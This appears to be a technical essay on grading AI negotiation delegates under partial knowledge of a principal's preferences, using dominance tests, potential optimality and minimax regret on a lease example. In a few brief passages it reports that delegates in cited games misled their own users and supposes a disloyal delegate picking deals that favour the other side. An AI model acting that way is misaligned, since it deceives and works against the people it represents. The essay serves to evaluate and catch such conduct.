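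Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved it in 2004 by using a set of functions. Their expected multi-utility theorem keeps three main requirements. If the person considers one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she considers the first at least as good as the third (transitivity). If she prefers C to A, she also prefers an even chance of C or D to an even chance of A or D, since the chance of D is common to both (independence). And if she considers each of a series of lotteries at least as good as its counterpart, the same holds for the lotteries that the two series approach (continuity). Under these axioms there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for any lotteries $p$ and $q$,

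$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

The left side means that she considers $p$ at least as good as $q$, and $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the expected utility of $p$. Without completeness, a set of utility functions replaces the single function, and she has no ranking of two lotteries when functions in the set strictly disagree about them. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, interprets the formula as unanimous agreement among a family of complete preferences. Leonetti also proves a version for lotteries over any countable list of outcomes and shows that it fails for uncountable ones, but this failure doesn't affect a list of five or 200 leases. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, strengthened the result by showing that every function in the set can be an Aumann utility.

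If every utility function consistent with the tenant's statements rates one deal at least as high as another, then that ranking follows from her statements and the axioms. If the functions disagree, neither ranking follows, and a grader who ranks the deals anyway is adding the grader's own preference. This is a good reason to rank deals only when the functions agree, at least for a principal willing to accept the axioms.

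The set in the theorem is also essentially unique. Any other set that represents the same preferences can differ only by rescaling the functions, adding constants to them, or including or omitting blends of them (and the limits of such blends). The three corners alone therefore represent the same preferences as the whole triangle.

Each function can be rescaled independently without changing any unanimous verdict, so the theorem doesn't provide the common scale that regret and averages need. It also doesn't require utilities to be additive, so the grader has to defend that assumption separately. The formula is the same whether the tenant has no preference between A and C or has one that nobody has asked about.

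### Contradictory and mistaken answers

Suppose the tenant gives her order of importance and then says she prefers D to C. Preferring D to C requires $w_2 \ge 2w_1 + 3w_3$, which is impossible if rent matters at least as much as flexibility. No weighting fits both statements, so the set is empty.

One repair is to let each inequality fail by a small amount and find the smallest total failure that makes the set non-empty. The original UTA method similarly attaches an error to the value of each deal and minimises the sum. For the tenant, the smallest repair keeps her order of importance and lets C beat D by 0.05. This leaves only the weighting (1/2, 1/2, 0), under which B is the best lease. This is alarming because two contradictory answers appear to give perfect knowledge of her preferences. The grader has to allow more than the minimum error to recover a set of reasonable size.

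Another approach is to delete as few statements as possible. Deleting the preference for D brings back the original triangle, in which A, B and C are each best somewhere. Deleting the claim that rent matters at least as much as flexibility leaves a different triangle, with corners (0, 1, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (0, 3/4, 1/4), and B is the best lease everywhere in it. Neither deletion is mathematically preferable, so it is best to ask the tenant which statement she would withdraw. If she isn't available, the grader can judge the deal under both sets and report only the conclusions that hold in each. For example, if the delegate signed B, the grader can say that B could be the best lease under either set.

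The approach has trouble with inaccurate or contradictory answers. In *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) point out that methods based on strict constraints and minimax regret can't handle them. Their program instead looks for a utility function that fits the answers as well as possible and tolerates some violations. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their questions on randomly generated utilities and left experiments with people for later work, so their results don't show how well their method handles human mistakes.

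A mistaken statement that is consistent with the principal's other statements is worse, because nothing alerts the grader to it. Suppose the tenant's true weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which make lease A worth 0.70 to her and lease C worth 0.60. If she misreads a question and says that she prefers C, the resulting inequality rules out her true weights, and C beats A under every weighting that remains. The grader then marks down a delegate that brings her A, the lease she would want, and treats that result as certain.

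The grader can reduce this risk by recording a preference for C as "C is no more than 0.05 worse than A". This helps when two deals are nearly equal in value, which is probably when people make the most mistakes. It wouldn't have helped the delegate here, because the true gap is 0.10. A question whose answer excludes a large part of the set is worth asking again in different words. It is also better to ask the principal to choose between two options than to ask questions with numbers in them. Braziunas and Boutilier note that people generally make such choices with less effort and more accurately.

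### When a language model does the translating

Most principals will brief a delegate in ordinary sentences, and a language model will probably turn those sentences into inequalities. In an example from Campigotto and colleagues, a customer wants a house in a safe area, close to her parents and to a kindergarten, with a garden if there are no parks nearby, for at most €300,000. The budget translates directly, and the garden becomes a logical condition (a park nearby or a garden). But "close to my parents" becomes a distance below a threshold that she hasn't given. The researchers leave such thresholds as symbols. A language model that has to produce a working formula may fill in two kilometres, and the grader will then treat that made-up number as something the customer said.

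A model could make the same mistake with the tenant's briefing. If she says, "I really need to keep the rent down," the model might record that as an order of importance, a large minimum weight on rent or a hard limit. Each leads to a different grade. For instance, if the model sets a minimum rent weight of 0.6, A beats C under every remaining weighting.

The closest recent evidence on how well a model understands a short briefing is the 61% agreement on book rankings in Anthropic's Project Swap. The disagreements reflect both bad translation and things the participants never mentioned, so the figure is only a rough guide to how accurately a model would translate a clear sentence. Translation has to be very accurate because each wrong inequality can exclude the person's true utility function. If a model translated each statement correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would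 get all ten statements in a set right only about 60% of the time.

An easy check is to turn each inequality back into a concrete choice and ask the principal about it before the negotiation, for example, "So you'd take a \$500 cut in rent over the best possible break clause?" The delegate should not run this check itself, since some delegates in Pan and colleagues' games misled their own users. The grader can also have two models translate the briefing separately and keep every utility function that either translation allows.

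Keeping more utility functions protects a loyal delegate from a bad translation of the principal's statements. But if the grader keeps every possible function, including those of a tenant who likes paying more rent, then even D is the best lease for somebody, and she can't fault a delegate for signing it. When a sentence has two plausible readings, she can keep both if they lead to the same verdict on the deal. Otherwise, she should ask the principal which one is right.

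## Testing whether one deal beats another under every admissible utility

The admissible utilities describe every tenant who could truthfully have given the briefing. To show that one lease beats another for all of them, a grader only needs to find the tenant who likes the first lease least relative to the second. If that tenant considers the first lease at least as good, all the others do too.

### The test step by step

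The value of lease $x$ minus the value of lease $y$ is a weighted sum of the differences between their scores. A linear program finds the admissible weighting that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\bigl(s_i(x)-s_i(y)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1\ge w_2\ge w_3\ge 0,\quad w_1+w_2+w_3=1.$$

If the minimum is negative, at least one admissible utility puts $y$ ahead, so $x$ doesn't dominate $y$. If the minimum is zero or more, the grader runs the program again for the maximum. A positive maximum then means $x$ dominates $y$, and a maximum of zero means the two leases are worth the same under every admissible utility. The minimum and maximum also settle whether $y$ dominates $x$, because the smallest lead of $y$ over $x$ is the largest lead of $x$ over $y$ with the sign changed.

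The grader should first confirm that at least one weighting fits the statements. If none does, the test is meaningless, because with no utilities to check, any deal would count as beating any other.

Here are the smallest and largest leads of the first lease over the second for each of the ten pairs, before the tenant has said anything and after she has given her order of importance.

| Pair | Lead before any statement | Lead after the order of importance | Result |
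|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.60 to 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.40 | Open |
| A, C | −0.40 to 0.30 | −0.13 to 0.30 | Open |
| A, D | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | A dominates D |
| A, E | −0.10 to 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.20 | A dominates E |
| B, C | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.05 | Open |
| B, D | 0.10 | 0.10 | B dominates D |
| B, E | −0.20 to 0.50 | −0.20 to 0.17 | Open |
| C, D | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.20 | C dominates D |
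| C, E | −0.10 to 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.20 | Open |
| D, E | −0.30 to 0.40 | −0.30 to 0.07 | Open |

Before the principal makes any statement, the test ranks only one of the ten pairs, B over D. Her single sentence allows it to rank three more and leaves A, B and C undominated. Kirkwood and Sarin's *Ranking with Partial Information* (1985) builds partial rankings of this kind. It shows when incomplete information about weights is enough to rank a pair, and uses the method to evaluate materials for nuclear waste containment.

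The minimum lead is worth recording along with the result. A's lead over D equals $0.5(w_1-w_2)$, so that result depends entirely on the tenant's claim that rent matters at least as much as flexibility. If flexibility mattered even slightly more to her than rent, D would be ahead. A's lead over E is never below 0.05, and E could overtake A only if flexibility had more than twice the weight of rent.

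A grader can miss dominance by calculating a separate range of values for each lease. After the tenant's statement, B is worth between 0.50 and 0.65, and D between 0.40 and 0.55. These ranges overlap, yet B is 0.10 ahead under every weighting. The overlap comes from comparing B's value under one weighting with D's value under another. *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 1992) presents PAIRS, a method that turns interval judgments about weights into both value ranges and dominance relations. The grader needs the dominance relations.

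With three known corners, the grader can do all this by hand. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) also tests dominance at the corners, but it lets issues interact in every possible way. Its model has $2^n-1$ unknown coefficients for $n$ issues, which is seven for the lease and 1,023 for a deal with ten issues. With ten issues, solving a linear program for each pair of deals is easier than finding the corners. To grade one signed lease out of 200, the grader only needs to compare it with the other 199.

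### Necessary and possible preference

The researchers who developed this test furthest were working on a different problem, how to rank many alternatives for a person who had ranked only a few examples. The older UTA method fits one utility function to the examples. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) keeps every additive utility function that fits them, an approach now called robust ordinal regression.

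One alternative is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every admissible utility function, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. It dominates the other if it is necessarily preferred and strictly better under at least one of these functions. The open pairs in the table are those where neither lease is necessarily preferred to the other. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) still uses both relations and finds them by solving linear programs for each pair.

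Necessary preferences are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C under every admissible utility, A also beats C under every admissible utility. This doesn't hold for possible preferences. D is possibly preferred to E because it is ahead when the weight is split evenly between rent and flexibility, and E is possibly preferred to B because it is ahead when all the weight is on rent, yet B beats D under every admissible utility. A delegate that linked these two comparisons to justify signing D over B would be combining the preferences of two different tenants.

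Each new statement can add necessary preferences and remove possible ones. As Salo and Hämäläinen point out in their review of preference programming, a deal that is at least as good as another under every admissible utility stays at least as good however many consistent statements follow. Its advantage can still disappear. For example, if the tenant added that rent and flexibility matter equally, A and D would tie.

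Greco and colleagues also leave the issue scores open, as UTA does. The linear program stays small because it needs values only at the levels that appear in the deals. For the lease, only one of the four results in the table, B over D, still holds when the scores are open. A's advantage over E, for example, depends on a rent of \$1,550 being better than one of \$1,650 by a known amount, but a tenant might not care about that difference.

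*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls necessary preference a conservative approach, because it requires every possible completion of the stated preferences to give the same answer. The paper also covers how to explain the results. It is easy to explain why A beats D. The two leases are equal on repairs, and A is worse by half of the flexibility scale but better by half of the rent scale, which the tenant has said is worth at least as much. She can check that reasoning and correct her statement if she disagrees.

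### Undominated deals that nobody would choose

A deal can be undominated without being the best under any admissible utility. Hazen's *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) treats three questions separately: whether a deal is undominated, whether it is best under some admissible utility, and whether the statements about the principal's preferences are consistent.

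Lease E shows the difference. Before the tenant has said anything, no lease dominates it, since it beats A on flexibility and the other three on rent. But E can't be the best lease under any weighting, because it beats A only if flexibility has more than twice the weight of rent, and it beats B only if rent has more than two and a half times the weight of flexibility.

A slightly larger linear program detects this. It looks for the weighting at which E does best against its strongest rival:

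$$\max_{w,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_w(E)-u_w(y)\ge t\ \text{ for every other lease } y,$$

where $u_w$ is the utility with weights $w$. If the highest possible $t$ is negative, the deal isn't potentially optimal. For E it is −0.08, at the weighting (0.6, 0.4, 0), where A and B are each worth 0.62 and E is worth 0.54. So a delegate that signed E cost the tenant at least 0.08 whatever she wants, even though the pairwise test finds nothing wrong.

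E is also a poor choice because the delegate could have done better by picking at random between A and B, either of which the landlord would have signed. Choosing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 gives average scores of 0.78, 0.38 and 0.33, which are higher than E's on all three issues. More generally, when utilities are additive with known scores and the statements are linear, a deal is potentially optimal exactly when no random choice among its rivals beats it under every admissible weighting. Ha and Haddawy describe being undominated by each single rival as equivalent to potential optimality, but E is a counterexample, since it passes the pairwise test and fails when all the rivals are considered together. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covers how to check each property separately, given any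 set of linear constraints on the weights.

Even so, a deal that is never optimal can be a better choice than a potentially optimal one. If the tenant turned out to care only about flexibility, E would leave her 0.5 behind B, while A would leave her 0.6 behind. Salo and Hämäläinen make a related criticism of SMAA, which recommends only potentially optimal alternatives. It excludes alternatives that do reasonably well across the whole set without ever coming first, which they consider rather optimistic when so much is unknown. Once the tenant gives her order of importance, A dominates E, so the problem disappears.

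### What failing and passing prove

Suppose the delegate signed D when the landlord would have signed B. The tenant is 0.10 worse off under every weighting. The grader can show this from the scores and the fact that she prefers lower rent, an easier exit and better repairs. A delegate that signed E instead of A also fails, but to show that, the grader also needs what the tenant said in her briefing about her priorities.

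The grader can prove a loss under every admissible utility only if the minimum is above zero. If A had been the only alternative to D, the test would show that no admissible tenant has a reason to prefer D. It wouldn't show that this tenant lost anything, because a tenant who weights rent and flexibility equally would value the two leases the same.

Whether the delegate is at fault also depends on whether the better deal was attainable. The strongest evidence that it was is an offer the landlord made and the delegate turned down. If the grader relies on reruns of the negotiation and the landlord agreed to B in only one of 50, she has little reason to fault the delegate for not getting it. Even when B was clearly attainable, the delegate may have had no way of knowing that. A failed check shows that the deal was inferior, but the grader has to look at how the delegate negotiated to find out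 whether it was careless, disloyal or just unlucky.

Passing the test proves much less, because deals A, B and C all pass even though A gives a tenant with equal weights only a third of the available value. A disloyal delegate could exploit this by choosing whichever undominated deal suits the other side best.

Passing also gets easier as deals cover more issues. If the scores were independent random numbers and the principal had said nothing, the chance that one of two deals is better on every issue would be one in four with three issues and one in 512 with ten. Real deals are probably even harder to rank this way, because the other side tends to concede on one issue in return for another. Greco and colleagues call the plain dominance relation "usually very poor" for this reason, and so they ask for further comparisons.

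With PRIME, the method based on imprecise ratios, questioning can stop while some pairs are still open, provided the decision maker accepts that another alternative may be more valuable than the one chosen. Salo and Hämäläinen illustrate PRIME by re-analysing a case study of international oil tanker negotiations. A principal choosing a deal can accept the risk that another is better, but a grader who treats an open pair as settled accepts that risk on her behalf.

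Even when the test can't settle a whole deal, it can still help with part of it. Robust Portfolio Modeling applies dominance to organisations choosing which projects to fund together, and computes all the undominated portfolios. From these, Mild, Liesiö and Salo (2005), in *RPM*, derive a "core index" that shows which projects an organisation can already accept or reject. Some projects are safe choices, which *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* says would "be surely recommended" even after further information. A grader can similarly look for safe terms. If the landlord would have added free parking to any of the leases, and parking could only help the tenant, then every undominated lease includes parking, and the delegate should have got it whether the tenant prefers A or C.

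### When one odd utility function blocks the result

When every admissible utility must agree that one deal beats another, a single exception blocks the verdict. Suppose the landlord would also have signed a sixth lease, F, at \$1,545 a month, with the worst break clause and the worst repairs on the scale. F scores 0.91 on rent and 0 on the other two terms. Hardly any tenant would choose it over A, because it saves \$5 a month and gives up everything else A offers.

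But no other deal dominates F, because the tenant's statement permits putting all the weight on rent, and under that weighting F is the best of the six. A delegate that signed F therefore passes, even though F beats A only when rent has more than 95% of the weight, which covers about half a percent of the triangle of admissible weightings.

The grader could require a minimum weight for each issue, because people don't usually brief a delegate on things that are worth nothing to them. If flexibility and repairs each have at least 2% of the weight, A dominates F. This is a mild assumption, and the grader could confirm it by asking the tenant whether she would make the trade for \$5. Other comparisons need a higher minimum. E can still beat C by 0.01 with a minimum of 10%, but C dominates E with a minimum of 12%, so a grader who picks 12% without asking the tenant is effectively deciding that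 comparison herself.

Greco and colleagues show how to use such assumptions without hiding them. The person sorts her statements by how confident she is in them, and the method labels each result with the highest confidence level at which it holds. Suppose the tenant is certain of her order of importance and fairly sure that rent matters at most twice as much as flexibility. Then A beats E at the higher level, but C beats E and A beats F only at the lower one. These labeled results seem the most useful for grading, because a delegate's developer can see which complaints would disappear if the tenant changed her mind about the second statement.

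The grader can also use a narrower family of utility functions. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) notes that a smaller family that still fits a person's observed preferences yields every prediction of the larger family and possibly more. The paper treats this as an advantage for learning preferences, but it is riskier in grading because the extra results are only as reliable as the assumption that removed the other functions. The grader can safely rule out tenants who enjoy paying more rent, but perhaps not tenants for whom one issue affects the value of another.

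Stochastic dominance, the best-known use of the same idea, applies when outcomes are uncertain. One gamble has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function, and higher under at least one. For money, this holds exactly when the better gamble offers at least as high a chance of reaching each target amount, and a higher chance for some target. Suppose that, because of variable charges, one flat is equally likely to cost \$1,600 or \$1,700 a month, and another is equally likely to cost \$1,650 or \$1,750. Everyone who prefers lower costs should prefer the first flat.

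Another flat always costs \$1,640, which is less than the first flat's average of \$1,650. A tenant who gains only if she pays \$1,600 or less would still prefer the first flat, so neither flat first-order dominates the other. But everyone who dislikes risk would prefer the \$1,640 flat, so it passes the narrower test of second-order stochastic dominance, which considers only those people.

Ha and Haddawy show that deals with several uncertain issues can be compared using the average score on each issue separately if utility is additive or if the issues vary independently of each other. Otherwise, this comparison can fail. For example, a tenant who values repairs only if she stays for years cares whether good repairs and a long stay come together, which can't be determined from separate averages.

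### The same inequalities applied to an AI system's values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use similar inequalities to test an AI system before anyone relies on it. They want a kind of driving test, with few questions, that a person can give to any robot. What they test is its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, or state. A policy $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if

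$$V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Here $R$ is the human's reward function, $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the highest expected reward any policy can collect from state $s$, and $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward that policy $\pi$ collects from $s$. In other words, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ from any starting state.

Brown and colleagues treat the human's reward function as fixed and are uncertain about the robot's, whereas a grader of deals knows the deal and is uncertain about the human's reward function. The geometry of the two problems is much the same. For Brown and colleagues, each choice between an optimal action and a worse one gives a linear inequality that the robot's reward weights should satisfy. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot with all-zero weights would satisfy the weak versions and yet be indifferent between helping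 and doing harm.

How many questions exact verification takes depends on what the tester can ask.

| What the tester can obtain | Queries needed for exact verification |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | One |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most one per feature of the reward |
| Its estimates of future reward | At most $k(d+1)$, for $k$ features and actions with up to $d$ possible next states |
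| Its preferences between whole courses of action | A number that grows logarithmically with the precision required |
| Samples of its actions | No finite number is enough |

The impossibility in the last row is simple to prove, because a robot that acts at random may happen to choose well in every test. A delegate that negotiates well in a hundred trials could likewise be acting at random, although such results make that very unlikely.

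In one small simulated world, where a robot has to reach a goal without entering water, two preference questions are enough to verify whether any rational robot is aligned. One checks whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the other whether it prefers dry ground to water. Across randomly generated grids, tests based on the robot's weights or preferences made no mistakes, while tests based only on its actions sometimes passed a misaligned robot.

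Brown and colleagues then used a driving simulation, where they had to build the test from a person's preferences. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and collecting more than 50 answers helped little. One perfect test needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of robots chosen so that about half were aligned. They judged which robots were aligned by checking whether a sample drive looked reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified". The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how well such a test would work for ordinary people.

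They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others that share the same states and reward function. In each environment, the robot chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The odds are slightly unfavorable in one environment and slightly favorable in the other, so the robot's choices show how much it values each state. The count of two somewhat understates the testing required, because the robot must give its choice for every state in each environment.

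All of the exact results assume that the robot consistently maximises some reward function and that its reward depends on the same features as the human's. Brown and colleagues consider linearity in these shared features their biggest assumption. The preference questions also require honest answers, which is a concern for AI delegates because those in Pan and colleagues' games often misled their own users.

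A grader could test the tenant's delegate this way before it meets the landlord, by asking which lease it would choose from each pair. With only the tenant's one statement to go on, the grader could mark just four of the ten answers, because she wouldn't know which lease the tenant prefers in the other six pairs. A delegate that believed rent had 90% of the weight and one that believed the weights were nearly equal would both get all four right, but then negotiate for different leases.

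## The maximum regret of a negotiated deal

The dominance test can't rank A, B and C or measure how much the tenant might lose if her delegate signs the wrong one. Regret measures this loss as the gap in value between the signed deal and the best attainable one. With a set of utility functions, each deal has a range of regrets, and the grader needs both ends of that range.

### From pairwise regret to minimax regret

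In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging decisions by their largest regret, for cases where the unknown was a fact about the world. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls the quantity "loss", partly because "regret" might suggest that the person eventually finds out what she missed, which the tenant may well never do. In 2003, Wang and Boutilier used the idea for software that is given the options but not its user's preferences, and in 2006 Boutilier and colleagues extended it to problems with far too many options to list.

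The calculation has three steps. Let $U$ be the set of admissible utilities. The pairwise maximum regret of deal $x$ relative to deal $y$ is the most by which $y$ can beat $x$:

$$R(x,y)=\max_{u\in U}\,\bigl[u(y)-u(x)\bigr].$$

The table of leads in the dominance test already contains these figures. A's lead over C runs from −0.13 to 0.30, so A's pairwise maximum regret relative to C is 0.13, and C's relative to A is 0.30. The maximum regret of $x$ is the largest of its pairwise figures, and minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any attainable deal achieves:

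$$MR(x)=\max_{y}R(x,y),\qquad MMR=\min_{x}MR(x).$$

Both $x$ and $y$ range over the attainable deals. Boutilier and colleagues explain the definition with an imaginary adversary. After the delegate signs, the adversary looks at the utility functions the principal hasn't ruled out and picks the one that makes the loss largest.

To find a deal's maximum regret, the grader only has to check the corners of the set of weightings, because each rival's lead over the deal is largest at one of them. If the corners are hard to list, she can solve one linear program for each rival instead. In the larger example, finding the maximum regret of all 200 leases this way takes 39,800 programs, 199 for each lease.

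At the other end of the range is the certain loss, the smallest regret of a deal over all admissible utilities:

$$CL(x)=\min_{u\in U}\,\max_{y}\,\bigl[u(y)-u(x)\bigr].$$

A deal's smallest regret, which is its certain loss, may lie between the corners. E's regret is 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20 at the three corners, but only 0.08 at the weighting (0.6, 0.4, 0). The linear program that tests for potential optimality computes this minimum, because a deal's certain loss is above zero exactly when no admissible utility makes the deal best.

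### The range of regret for each lease

Here are the ranges after the tenant's one statement, along with the lowest value each lease could have for her.

| Deal | Certain loss | Maximum regret | Who would regret it most | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.133 | A tenant with equal weights | 0.467 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | A tenant who cares only about rent | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | A tenant who cares only about rent | 0.60 |
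| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | A tenant who cares only about rent | 0.40 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.20 | Either of these | 0.40 |

A has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret of this negotiation is 0.133. If the delegate signed A, the tenant lost at most 0.133, provided her briefing was truthful. B has a higher maximum regret, but this doesn't show that a delegate who signed it chose badly, because B might be exactly the lease the tenant wanted. A low maximum regret is good evidence in a delegate's favor, while a high one mostly reflects how little the principal said. The grader can prove that the principal lost something by the deal only if the certain loss is above zero.

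That is why she should report both figures. E has a smaller maximum regret than B or C, although A is better than E under every admissible weighting. E's rent is close to A's, so a tenant who cares only about rent would lose 0.20 with E, compared with 0.30 with C and 0.40 with B. A grader who ranked delegates by maximum regret alone would therefore put a delegate that agreed to E, which is certainly not the client's best deal, above delegates that agreed to B or C, which might be.

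A dominated deal can't have a smaller maximum regret than the deal that dominates it, so E can't rank above A, though it can rank above deals that don't dominate it. Savage saw a related problem and added a "principle of admissibility", which rules out dominated choices when several tie for the smallest maximum regret. This is enough for someone choosing a deal, but a grader also has to rank the other deals.

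If the principal's later statements are true, they can narrow the range but not widen it. Wang and Boutilier point out that further information about utilities can't raise minimax regret. The same is true of each deal's maximum regret, because new information can only remove utility functions from the set the adversary chooses from. For the same reason, the certain loss can't fall. If the tenant added that she prefers C to A, C's maximum regret would drop from 0.30 to 0.05.

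### Deals too numerous to list

A commercial contract with 20 terms can have millions of versions, too many to compare in pairs. Boutilier and colleagues handle such cases with mixed integer programs, in which some unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a house has a garage. The program searches over combinations of terms without listing every deal.

Finding the minimax deal would still require one constraint for every possible rival. Constraint generation avoids this by starting with a short list of rivals and adding to it only when necessary. The five leases provide a simple example.

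1. Start with one possible complaint, that of a tenant who cares only about rent and would rather have had A. The best lease against this complaint is A itself, with a regret of zero.
2. Find the tenant who would regret A most. She has equal weights, wants C and loses 0.133. Add her complaint to the list.
3. Find the lease that does best against both complaints. It is still A, at 0.133, and no other tenant would regret it more, so the search ends.

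In each round, the regret against the short list is a lower bound on minimax regret, and the true maximum regret of the current choice is an upper bound. The program stops when the two bounds are equal. Someone who stops it early still knows the gap between them.

The list usually stays very short. For a house-buying problem with 47,775,744 configurations, the method needed seven constraints and took 0.48 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. For a version of the car rental problem with 61,917,360,000 configurations, it needed 63 constraints and 15 seconds. On random problems with about $2.8\times10^{16}$ possible constraints, it used 47 on average. These results depend on the values splitting into small groups of terms, with at most five in the car problem. In these cases, the only information was an upper and a lower bound on each value. Statements that compare two whole deals link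 the values to one another. Boutilier and colleagues describe a more general program for such statements but give no timings.

Grading a deal is easier than choosing one, because the grader already knows which deal the delegate signed and only has to compute its maximum regret. With bounds on each value, the grader can do this by solving a single integer program.

For some problems, finding the best option is hard even when the weights are known. In *RIGA*, Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) study routes through hundreds of cities with several competing objectives. Their program keeps a small population of weightings, finds a good route for each with an existing solver, and uses regret to choose its questions. It needed at most 25 questions with 300 cities and seven objectives. But it compares only the routes it has generated, so a grader who used the method might miss a better deal and understate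 the regret.

### Why not use the worst-case value?

A simpler cautious rule, called maximin, is to judge each deal by its lowest value under any admissible utility, shown in the last column of the table. Maximin favors C, which is worth 0.60 to every tenant, and ranks B above A.

Savage considered maximin untenable and used a ladder to show why. A man suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one costs him 1 unit. If he uses the old one, he loses 10 units through injury if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Under maximin he should buy, because the worst result of buying is −1 and the worst result of using the old ladder is −10. This holds however many tests suggest that the old ladder is sound, since only buying guarantees that he loses no more than 1. Regret also counts the 2 units he gives up by replacing a sound ladder, so the test results can matter.

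Researchers disagree about whether regret always avoids the problem. According to Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015), Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. In the lease example, at least, new information does change the result, with C dropping from 0.30 to 0.05.

Maximin has a more practical fault for a grader: its verdict depends on where she puts the zero of each scale. She scored the rents from \$2,000 down to \$1,500. If she had put the zero at \$1,850 and kept every dollar worth the same, all five leases would have lost 0.3 on rent. This would not have changed any tenant's preferences or any regret, because regret is a difference in value between two leases. But C's lowest value would have fallen to 0.30 and A's only to 0.367, so maximin would have favored A.

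The worst-case value also depends on the market, not just on the delegate's work. A delegate that gets the best lease available from a stubborn landlord may score lower than one that does a poor job with a generous landlord. Subtracting the value of the best attainable deal removes much of this effect, but the grader then has to know what that deal was.

### A lease nobody signed can change the grade

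Suppose we learn that the landlord would also have signed lease G, with scores of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0. The rent is \$1,800, and the tenant gets the best break clause and the best repairs on the scale. A's maximum regret rises from 0.133 to 0.333, because a tenant with equal weights would much prefer G. C's maximum regret stays at 0.30, because the tenant who would regret C most cares only about rent and wouldn't choose G. The minimax choice therefore moves from A to C, although neither lease has changed. G itself isn't chosen because its maximum regret is 0.50.

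Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this as a known difficulty with the criterion, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The new choice, C, is also odd in this example because, with G on the list, it isn't the best lease for any admissible tenant. G beats C when rent has less than two-thirds of the weight, and A beats C when rent has more. C's certain loss is therefore about 0.03, while A's is still zero.

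If the aim is to choose between A and C, letting G reverse the choice is hard to defend. Regret is easier to defend when the aim is to measure what the delegate gave up. A tenant with equal weights lost more by getting A if G was available, and she would not see this in a grade that ignored G. To compare two delegates directly, the grader can use pairwise regret, which no third lease affects. A delegate that chose A over C risked 0.13 of its client's value, while one that chose C over A risked 0.30.

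*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, whereas a close estimate of the weights does. A delegate might learn just enough about the tenant to choose well among these five leases, then do badly when she next moves and the landlord offers a different set. A small maximum regret shows that the delegate knew enough for this negotiation, but it isn't evidence that the delegate understands the tenant.

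### The unit in which regret is measured

When the grader says that A risks a loss of 0.133 and C risks 0.30, she is comparing losses for two different possible tenants. A's loss is for a tenant with equal weights, and C's is for one who cares only about rent. The comparison makes sense only if a loss of 0.1 matters equally to both, and nothing the actual tenant said establishes that.

The scale used so far gives the value 1 to an imaginary lease with the best terms on every issue and 0 to one with the worst, whatever the weights. Wang and Boutilier also put every utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as a convenience. Another reasonable scale gives 1 to the best attainable lease and 0 to the worst attainable one under each weighting, so regret is the share of the available value the tenant missed. A third expresses each loss as the cut in monthly rent that would make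 up for it, assuming every dollar counts the same even below \$1,500.

| Deal | Maximum regret, original scale | Maximum share of available value missed | Maximum loss in rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.133** | 0.67 | \$200 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | \$200 |
| C | 0.30 | **0.60** | **\$150** |
| D | 0.50 | 1.00 | \$250 |
| E | 0.20 | 1.00 | \$300 |

A wins on the first scale and C on the other two. A's loss of 0.133 looks small, but a tenant with equal weights gains only a third of a point from the full \$500 range of rents, so it would take a \$200 cut in rent to compensate her. E goes from second place to last. (On the second scale, the largest figure need not occur at a corner, because the grader divides by a range that varies with the weights. In this example, it does.)

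Boutilier and colleagues argue that reporting only rankings would throw away too much, because without some measure of the strength of preferences, the grader cannot say how good a deal is when it may not be the best. A delegate that missed the ideal lease by \$5 a month would look the same as one that missed it by \$300.

The grader should probably choose a unit the principal can understand and fix it before seeing the results. Money works well for a tenant, who can say whether \$150 a month is a lot to her, though the conversion fails if she might give rent no weight at all. The grader should also check whether the ranking changes with the scale. Some results are the same on any scale. D and E, for example, have a certain loss above zero on all three, because rescaling a utility function can change the size of a loss but can't turn it into a gain.

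### When the worst case is hard to believe

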